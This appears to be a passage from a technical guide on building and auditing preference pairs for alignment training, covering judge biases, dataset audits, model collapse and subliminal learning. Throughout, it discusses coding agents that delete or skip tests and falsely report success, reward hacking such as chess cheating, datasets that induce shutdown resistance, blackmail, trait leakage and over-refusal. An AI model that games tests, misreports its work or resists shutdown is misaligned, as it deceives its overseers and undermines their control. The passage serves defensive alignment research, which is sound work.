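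The evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between a judge's verdict and the difference in answer length, with correlations below 0.011 for every model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this more directly by padding some answers and cutting content from others. Most of the five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five usually recognised when the longer answer was more complete. Padding adds length without improving quality, so it may reveal a bias that a correlation over ordinary answers hides. Judges that also read images do worse, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them even more vulnerable to length than to position.

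Raw agreement with human labels can make a judge look better than it is. In the example above, a judge that accepted every pair would be right 90% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge matches the true labels, and $p_e$ is how often it would match them if it accepted and rejected pairs at random in the same proportions. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. The judge in the table matches the true labels 93.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the judge that accepts everything, but its kappa is 0.68.

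On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that experts had compared, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Some of this gap may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. On RewardBench, whose chosen and rejected answers are more like contrastive pairs, the best judges reached a kappa of about 0.9. But a judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A developer therefore has to test a judge on hand-labelled examples of the fault in question.

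### When the generator is also the judge

A judge may also favour its own writing. This self-preference is hard to measure because a model may rate its own text higher simply for being better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Results also differ between models. *Judging the Judges* found that judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently prefer those from their own model family.

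The risk that a judge model will approve a failed revision is greatest when it wrote only the corrected half of each pair. Any preference for its own writing then favours the response labelled as corrected. The judge may also miss a fault for the same reason it failed to remove it.

In Gallego's role-play experiment, Mixtral wrote the answers, revised them and scored them, then graded the trained models. GPT-4 graded the same models and ranked the training methods in the same order, giving rDPO 4.82 out of 5 and DPO 4.70. This agreement suggests that using Mixtral as its own judge did not distort the comparison, although GPT-4 didn't check the individual training pairs.

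The same problem can affect tests of the trained model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, a model that shares its lineage or another model in its family. If Claude writes the pairs and also grades the coding agent, the agent may score well partly because it has learned to write like Claude. Even with an unrelated judge, faults it can't detect will go unnoticed if the developer uses it both to filter the data and to measure the result. Gallego's safety experiment used the same type of score at both stages.

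A high score does not show that an example teaches the right thing. Anthropic used its reward model to select transcripts for training, but this did not fix the model's blackmail behaviour.

### Finding irrelevant differences across the dataset

A pair can pass every one of these checks and still contribute to a shortcut, if the same irrelevant difference recurs across the dataset.

A simple audit tries to tell the two halves apart without looking at the behaviour. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived how well a single irrelevant feature can do this. If a share $p^+$ of the preferred answers have the feature and a share $p^-$ of the rejected ones do, the accuracy of guessing from that feature alone is

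$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p^+ - p^-|$$

If 70% of corrected versions contain a bulleted list and 20% of misaligned ones do, someone could use the lists alone to identify the corrected version 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. The developer should also compute this figure for each type of task. If corrected versions are longer than misaligned ones in coding tasks and shorter in research tasks, the overall figure for length may be close to 50% even though length is a reliable clue in both.

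Curci and colleagues applied this check to pairs in which a larger model wrote the preferred answer and a smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected answer, a method that had worked for Geng and colleagues. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and in 87% of pairs from two Gemma models. Two pairings of OLMo models showed no length bias, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers using only formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs. On school maths answers, it scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

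Training on data from a single pair of models also gave poor results. OLMo2-1B-SFT lost 0.1 points on average, compared with a gain of 4.8 points from the original data, which came from many models and a judge. During training, models learned to rank single-pair answers correctly about 27% more often, but their benchmark scores didn't improve. This casts doubt on the idea that two models from one family write alike enough for their irrelevant differences to average out.

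When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, results improved for three of the four target models. They did not remove the formatting differences directly, so the evidence that those differences caused the poor results is indirect. The audit also covers only the features that someone listed.

Shuffling the labels is a useful check on an audit of the pairs. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a model's internal activity differed on average between preferred and rejected answers, and the difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. This shows that the difference was real, but not whether it came from the answers' quality or their style.

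### Describing what a dataset rewards

Other methods look for patterns that nobody has listed in advance. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover the principles behind a set of preferences:

1. A language model reads each pair and its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. Software groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
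4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and software counts how often the result matches the label.
5. Software discards principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and ranks the rest.

Researchers test the resulting constitution by having a model use it to label new pairs. This is a weak test on ordinary human preferences, because the model would mostly agree with people anyway. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label in AlpacaEval. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time by default and 66% of the time with a constitution derived from 65 pairs. With 324 pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. The method clearly detected that something was wrong, but reversing GPT-4o's default choices would have matched about 73% of the labels in the smaller test. Different constitutions can also explain the same data, so a plausible principle is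 not necessarily the one the target model will learn.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two answers' embeddings. This gave about 32 features per dataset, with four active in a typical pair. A language model then described each feature, for example "refuses user's request", and a regression estimated how the feature affected which answer was preferred, after controlling for length.

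The features scored 67% at predicting preferences, compared with 77% for a reward model, where guessing scores 50%. In a sample of 5,000 choices that annotators had explained in writing, an active feature matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random. On a different dataset, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) measured 60% accuracy for this method and 84% for a group of specialised reward models. The features therefore miss much of what determines the preferences in a dataset.

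These checks can still find serious problems. In votes from LMArena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though many of the refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%. Inverse constitutional AI had missed the pattern. But Movva and colleagues left out coding and maths questions, so the method is untested on data like the date-program pairs.

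In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's own activations to predict which groups of features would become more or less common after DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset. They then checked the predictions against a trained model. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. Separate predictions for different kinds of prompt explained 58%.

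The detailed version is less accurate but more useful for safety. An overall count can show that preferred answers contain more refusals, but not whether they refuse dangerous requests or ordinary ones. The audit also found pairs in Dolci that rewarded helping with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. But the test prompts also came from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

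### Predicting side effects

A developer may also want to know whether the pairs will change a particular trait, such as dishonesty. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. To extract one, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combined 20 prompts with five ways of asking the model to show the trait, giving 100 answers. The activity on answers that show the trait, minus the activity on answers that don't, gives the vector $v$. For contrastive pairs, the projection that matters is

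$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\big[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\big] \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

where $h$ is the model's average activity as it reads an answer. If $v$ represents dishonesty, a positive shift warns that the corrected versions look more dishonest to the model than the misaligned ones.

This works only if the vector exists and represents the intended trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits and found that the standard method could not extract an "evil" direction from one safety-trained model, although a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked. The method can therefore fail for the traits developers most want to screen for. A vector that steers a model well also may not predict the effect of training, so it helps to compare the projections with the results of a few small training runs first.

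After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset about business skills had unexpectedly made the model less honest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report this example in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They also built 6,575 small SFT datasets that look ordinary but each cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown.

Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and predicted a behaviour that each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model was right 86% of the time, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour the dataset was designed to cause counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. All three models used as auditors missed the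 intended behaviour in 20% of the full collection.

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that would fool auditors, so these figures probably understate how well an audit would do on ordinary data. They also didn't test preference pairs. Still, reading the data is not enough to rule out side effects, particularly since some traits can pass to a model through data that shows no sign of them.

### Testing in unfamiliar situations

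After training, the developer can measure behaviour directly, ideally in situations that the pairs never covered.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how behaviour in the training domain relates to behaviour elsewhere. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. The rates followed an approximately straight line after a standard transformation:

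$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the two subjects. For example, if $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers half the time in the training domain would give them 31% of the time in the new one. The researchers fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. Its predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers.

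A developer could use such a line to estimate how far a fault has spread, but would first need some measurements in the new domain. The line can also differ between models, and it changes when training updates only some of the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to misbehave, so it is not yet known whether corrections spread in the same regular way. Testing an agent in held-out situations cannot show that it will behave well in every other situation.

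### Controls that change the labels

A good result on new tasks doesn't show that the contrast between the two halves produced it. Any further training might have had the same effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a useful set of controls, which reuse the same 5,000 preference pairs with different labels or a different loss. The table adds equal pairs, in which both halves are acceptable:

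| Control | Change to the training | What it would mean if the result stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Swap the two halves in a random half of the pairs | The improvement doesn't depend on the preferences |
| Reversed labels | Swap the two halves in every pair | The test may not measure the intended behaviour |
| Equal pairs | Use two acceptable answers to each prompt | The model didn't need to see the fault to improve |
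| Corrected half only | Use SFT on the corrected versions | The misaligned versions added little |
| Misaligned half only | Use SFT on the misaligned versions | The improvement comes from something both halves share |

Equal pairs can also reveal harm caused by the training method. Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs in which both responses were refusals, and the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests, a sign of likelihood displacement.

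Controls such as reversing the labels can't show which difference between the misaligned and corrected versions mattered. If every corrected version is both honest and short, reversing the labels will make the agent less honest and more long-winded. The developer can conclude that the labels had an effect, but not that the agent learned honesty itself. Testing this requires pairs in which length and honesty vary separately. A model trained on reversed labels also learns to prefer cheating, so it should run only in an isolated environment.

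### Matched harmful and harmless prompts

A model can look safer only because it refuses more. Gallego checked for this with 61 harmless prompts, on which OpenHermes scored 0.64 after DPO and 0.71 after rDPO. The difference is about four prompts, too few to show a real improvement. Ordinary harmless prompts are also a weak test, because over-refusal mostly affects requests that resemble harmful ones.

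A better test matches each harmful prompt with a harmless one that uses similar words, like Kim and Kim's requests to blow up a house and a balloon. The model passes a match only if it declines the harmful request and helps with the harmless one. Scoring the matches catches behaviour that an average would hide:

| Behaviour | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests answered | Average | Matches passed |
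|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses half of each at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Usually tells them apart | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80–90% |

Yang, Mi and colleagues do much the same for agents with families of four tasks, which also vary how risky the work looks. If one task involved an obsolete test and its match involved a test that had just revealed a bug, a coding agent that always deleted the test would fail one of the two tasks, and so would an agent that never deleted it.

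A matched test shows whether the model can tell these particular requests apart. It is a poor measure of how helpful the answers are, so a vague answer to the harmless request may pass unless someone grades its quality. The test is also less informative if the training pairs resembled it.

### Removing one step at a time

To find out which parts of a pipeline are worth keeping, developers can remove or replace one step and train again. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of corrected versions for safety pairs. Refusals written by people made the trained model refuse too much and forget other abilities, while refusals that the target model wrote itself under a system prompt did not. The developers attribute this to the high perplexity of the human refusals, meaning that the target model found their wording very unlikely. Developers could therefore use a little compute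 before training to measure the perplexity of the corrected versions, and look closely at those with the highest values.

A single comparison can mislead because training runs vary. Some of Ye and colleagues' datasets did not produce the same side effect when training was repeated. A developer should therefore train on each version several times before attributing a small gain to a step.

Removing steps one at a time can also make a useful step look worthless. Suppose a rule and a judge both catch corrected versions in which the agent still deletes the test. Removing either one changes almost nothing, because the other catches the same failures, but removing both lets all of these versions into the training data. Developers should therefore try removing overlapping steps together as well as separately.

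## What happens when models train on their own corrections for many rounds

Training changes the mistakes a model makes, so pairs made for the old model soon go out of date. Developers therefore often work in rounds. In each round, the current model writes answers, a reviser corrects them or a judge ranks them, and developers train on the resulting pairs to produce the model for the next round. In the date-program example, the first round might teach the agent not to delete the 29 February test. If the agent then starts marking the test to be skipped, the second round can correct that.

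When one model and its descendants do all of this work, little new information enters the loop after the start. The data can lose diversity by chance, even if nobody judges the answers, because each model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output. It can also drift towards whatever the judge rewards, because the judge makes the same kind of choice in every round.

### How repeated sampling loses diversity

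Researchers call the loss of diversity "model collapse". In the best-known paper on it, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned that indiscriminate training on model-generated data causes irreversible defects. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

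The simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a language model. The "model" has only two parameters, a mean and a variance. In each round, it generates $n$ numbers, and the next model estimates its own mean and variance from those numbers alone. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so on average the estimate is slightly too small:

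$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_k^2\big] = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 numbers per round, 100 rounds leave $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original variance on average. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because a few runs end with unusually high variance.

Correcting the variance estimate by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the average variance constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in any single run shrinks to zero with probability 1. A low estimate makes the next sample narrower, and no step in the loop pushes the variance back toward its original value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by treating the process as a random walk.

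However, the shrinkage takes roughly $n$ rounds, so three rounds with 10,000 samples each would remove only about 0.03% of the variance on average.

Rare cases disappear sooner than common ones. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that only learns how often each word occurs, and found that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the word's original count. By their formula, a word that occurs five times in the first dataset has about a 42% chance of vanishing within ten rounds, while a word that occurs 50 times has almost no chance. The same could happen to rare types of cheating. If only five of the first round's pairs show an agent redefining equality to pass a test, later datasets may contain no such pairs, and training would no longer discourage it.

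Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. With no original data in later rounds, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, so the method itself probably removed some variety.

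### The dispute over how serious it is

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the damage comes from discarding old data. They pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data didn't explain this, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. For linear regression, they proved that accumulating data keeps the error below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are.

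The protection came from keeping a fixed set of good examples that later rounds could not overwrite. People didn't have to write those examples, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original TinyStories. A developer might get similar protection by keeping the carefully checked pairs from the first round.

Keeping the old data doesn't prevent all degradation. In the same study, a model that generated faces still stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulated synthetic data can make the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

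The most pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger datasets can stop improving a model. In their simplest setting, linear regression, the extra error that remains with unlimited data is approximately

$$\zeta \approx p^2\, \mathrm{tr}(\Delta)$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $\Delta$ describes how far the synthetic data differs from the real data. More data can't remove this error. But at 1% synthetic data, $p^2$ is 0.0001, so the extra error is 10,000 times smaller than with synthetic data alone. "Collapse" here means that progress stops, and the model may still be very good when it does.

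The two sides therefore mostly measure different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether extra data keeps reducing it. The error can stay bounded over many rounds and still stop falling as data is added.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They point out that the error in the OPT-125m experiment rose, then levelled off, which counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. In their view, the most alarming forecasts are based on the assumption that developers delete all earlier data after each round, which companies don't do when they pretrain models on web text. They still expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many.

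### Which assumptions fit alignment data

That argument is about pretraining, and it is weaker for contrastive pairs. Old web pages stay useful, but a developer has a reason to discard old pairs because they show mistakes that the agent may no longer make. Replacing all the data in each round is therefore a more realistic assumption for alignment training. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that replacement can preserve the variance in the bell-curve example, but only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly from round to round.

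Other assumptions of the collapse experiments fit alignment training less well. It usually runs for a few rounds instead of 100, and it starts from a pretrained model that already has broad knowledge. Developers also filter and edit the answers, while the bell-curve model learns from whatever its predecessor produces.

"Real data" also means something different here. Dohmatob and colleagues count data as synthetic if its distribution differs from the test data's. For a coding agent, the standard is the behaviour the developer wants, and a model-written correction may be closer to that than a human's. The harm comes from the reviser's consistent mistakes, such as always overlooking skipped tests, and generating more pairs won't fix those.

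### Drift towards what the judge rewards

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when someone selects the data in each round. The model writes several candidates, a judge picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the chosen answers. The judge is more likely to pick candidates with a higher reward $r(y)$. If there are very many candidates, each round changes an answer's probability to

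$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\, e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_t}\big[e^{r(y')}\big]}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the probability by the exponential of the reward and then rescales so that everything adds up to 1. Suppose the agent writes an honest report half the time and a false one half the time, and the judge scores the honest report one point higher. The odds in favour of honesty grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in every round. The table shows the share of honest reports, along with two slower versions of the loop:

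| Round | Many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, but two-thirds of the data is the original even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| 2 | 88% | 72% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 60% |

This is what the developer wants if the judge is right. But if the judge gives the extra point to "All tests pass" because it sounds more successful, the same three rounds make 95% of the reports false. A weaker bias takes longer to have this effect. With a gap of 0.1, the favoured report reaches 57% after three rounds and 95% after 30. A slight preference for long answers could therefore be harmless in one round but dominate after many.

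After $t$ rounds with many candidates, the model is identical to one trained by reinforcement learning on that reward with a drift penalty of $\beta = 1/t$. Each round of selection therefore has the same effect as loosening that penalty, even though the developer never changes a setting.

Selection also removes the variety it depends on. Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round brings a minimum improvement proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$ across the model's answers. As low-scoring answers disappear, the variance falls to zero and improvement stops. The model ends up with only the highest-scoring answers it could already write at the start. A reviser can go beyond this limit by writing a correction that the target would almost never produce, but then the reviser's judgement affects every round.

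An experiment with images shows how a bias can appear without anyone intending it. Researchers trained a generator on ten classes of picture and favoured the images that a classifier was most confident about. The reward didn't explicitly depend on class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and over ten rounds the classes became increasingly unequal in size. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

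### The "collapse" in the Llama 3-8B replication

*Constitution or Collapse?*, which replicated Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, reported a collapse after much less training. The model trained on 10,000 of its own revised answers, then with DPO on 5,000 pairs of new answers, with GPT-4o choosing the less harmful answer in each pair. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%, which is the reported 40% gain in harmlessness. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, which is the reported 9% loss in helpfulness. Most of that loss came from the second turn of each conversation, where the score dropped by a full point.

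In the collapse, the model ended its answers by repeating polite phrases such as "Have a great day! :)" over and over. The cause was traced to the revisions used for SFT, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had copied this defect, and a filter for repeated text might have prevented the collapse. This isn't model collapse in the sense used by Shumailov and colleagues, because the pipeline ran only once and no later model learned from the final model's output.

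The paper attributes the defect to the model's small size, because the original 52-billion-parameter model didn't have it, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. The defect would matter more if training were repeated. If the trained model had written the next round's revisions, they would probably have contained even more of these endings, and a judge told to look only for harm would have had no reason to reject them.

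### When further rounds stop helping

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them itself, and DPO then trains it to prefer the best answer to the worst. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) ran this loop for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B. The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

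The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike. As they converge, the gradient difference that drives DPO disappears, so training stalls. The rejected answers were losing the fault that they would still contain in a good minimal pair, so there was little left to learn.

Wang and colleagues addressed this by using the original model's worst answer as the rejected one whenever it scored lower than the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary "future" model and used its best answer as the chosen one if it scored higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this took about as much computing as four ordinary rounds. Llama-3.1-8B then won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4, against 21.5 with ordinary self-rewarding.

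These evaluations measure general answer quality, and the method may work less well for removing a specific fault. Transcripts from the original agent would still show it deleting tests, which gives a clear contrast. But if the current agent now skips tests instead, the developer also needs new examples of that.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model with SFT on its own top-rated answers, which gave worse results than DPO. The model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 8.7% to 9.6% over two rounds, then fell to 6.6% by the fourth.

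Other loops show a similar rise and fall even when the answers can be checked. *Better, Faster* (2026) describes a small Qwen model training on its own solutions to medical questions. With the established methods STaR and ReST-EM, accuracy rose and then declined when the number of rounds increased from three to five. The paper suggests this happens because a model solves easy questions most often, so they fill up the training data. A similar imbalance for the coding agent would be thousands of honest reports about bugs it had fixed and very few about a test that still fails. A method that collected more hard examples kept improving the medical model, but by less each time.

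*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains why repeated self-training can work at first. A better model produces more answers that pass the check, which gives the next round more data. The theory also predicts that the gains eventually level off.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start, because the first model's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the reward in their proof is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer, so the loop makes likely answers more likely. With a drift penalty of strength 1, each ideal update squares the probabilities and rescales them. An agent that writes the false report 60% of the time would write it 96% of the time after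 three rounds. The proof guarantees that the model becomes more consistent, which helps only if its most likely answer is already right.

A model may also keep making changes after they have stopped being useful. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes GPT-4o repeatedly revising its own prompt. About 30% of the distinct words were new in each round, even when no failure had been demonstrated. In one case, the model claimed a "significant improvement" when it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels. This experiment involved no training, but the fourth revision of the grocery-store answer in Constitutional AI had the same problem. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to when to stop, and the model's own account of its progress isn't much better.

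### Checks from outside the loop

An external check adds information that the model doesn't have. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a check, the digits degraded badly and lost their variety. When a verifier removed poor images in each round, the model's final digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

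They also analysed this loop in linear regression, where the model converges over many rounds to the verifier's estimate. Making the verifier stricter changes how quickly the model converges but not where it ends up, so it can't correct for the verifier's bias. Early gains may even reverse, because the model can pass close to the truth on its way to a biased verifier's estimate.

Rerunning the test suite is a good external check for the date program because the result doesn't depend on a model's evaluation. If the developer has to rely on a judge model instead, the agent will pick up the judge's biases over many rounds. Using a different judge in some rounds, or having people audit a fresh sample each round, would make it harder for one bias to build up.

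### Human data, stronger revisers and diversity checks

There is good evidence for keeping old data, but much less for adding fresh human data. The 10% of original text in the OPT-125m experiment and the two-thirds of real pictures in the image experiment both came from the starting dataset. Yi and colleagues cite earlier work in which generative models got steadily worse without enough fresh real data, but none of these studies added new human corrections to an alignment loop. Old data can stabilise the loop, but it can't cover faults that appear later. New human corrections could, so they would probably be most useful where the latest agent has started to behave differently.

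Old data can also hold back improvement. In the last column of the table above, the original mix keeps the share of honest reports at 60%, because half of the original reports are false. A developer should therefore keep the verified corrections from earlier rounds and leave out the uncorrected answers, except as the rejected half of a pair.

Using a stronger model to revise answers is another way to bring in outside information. *Constitution or Collapse?* proposes having a more advanced model clean up the revisions before training, but doesn't test this. The target model would then learn the stronger model's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Lee and colleagues' experiments with ThinkSafe suggest that training on another model's wording can damage the target's reasoning. It may be safer for the stronger model to point out problems and let the target rewrite its own answer.

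Diversity checks can show when a loop is running out of information, though they don't add any. Developers can track the gap in scores between the two halves of each pair, the similarity of the halves, and the number of different faults in each round's data. They can also avoid sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most likely words. In the TinyStories experiments, this made the models deteriorate faster than sampling at the normal temperature of 1. None of these studies measured how much a developer gains by stopping when a diversity check gives a warning.

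Averages can hide the loss of rare cases, so these checks should cover each type of fault separately. For the coding agent, the developer could keep some impossible tasks from the first round out of all training, including some that had led the agent to redefine equality or recognise the tested input. Rerunning these tasks after every round would show whether an old way of cheating had come back once the data no longer contained pairs about it. If it had, the developer could return to an earlier version of the model and put those pairs back.

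## Traits of the generating model that pass through the pairs unnoticed

A model can pick up a trait from the model that wrote its training data, even when no example shows that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. If it happens with contrastive pairs, a slight fault in the generator or judge could pass to the trained model through correctly labelled pairs that show no sign of it.

### Preferences learned from lists of numbers

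Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists such as "192, 437, 362, 144, 711", and software discards any answer that contains more than numbers.
3. A student, which starts as the same model, trains on these lists with SFT and without the system prompt.
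4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. When Feng and colleagues tested this with cats, a Qwen2.5-7B student named cats up to 87% of the time. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that, without such training, the same model names a given target animal about 5% of the time.

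Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that gave malicious answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students trained on these teachers' number lists became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references had survived the filter. Cloud answers that even the model that wrote the lists does no better than chance at identifying which trait they carry.

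The result closest to the coding agent comes from *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which steered a teacher to cheat at chess in games it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. But these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain much more information than the text alone. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. Students that saw only the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but not how to predict them. Text alone was enough to pass on a simpler skill, counting letters. A student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60% after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers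 to unrelated questions.

### Why a shared starting model matters

In the original work, the love of owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta$. On any input, its output then differs from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its parameters change by

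$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \langle \delta, \Delta \rangle = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the argument no longer works.

This calculation assumes that the teacher's trait came from training, whereas the owl teacher's came from a system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompted teacher's trait passes mainly through a single vector like those used in activation steering.

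### Logit-linear selection

Preference pairs can carry a hidden trait even if no model with that trait wrote them. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed this with a method called logit-linear selection. It takes an ordinary preference dataset and scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction $s$ raises a model's preference for the chosen answer:

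$$w = \big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

If the chosen answer's log-probability is 2.0 higher than the rejected one's without the instruction and 2.3 higher with it, the pair's score is 0.3. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs, and the student trains on them without the instruction.

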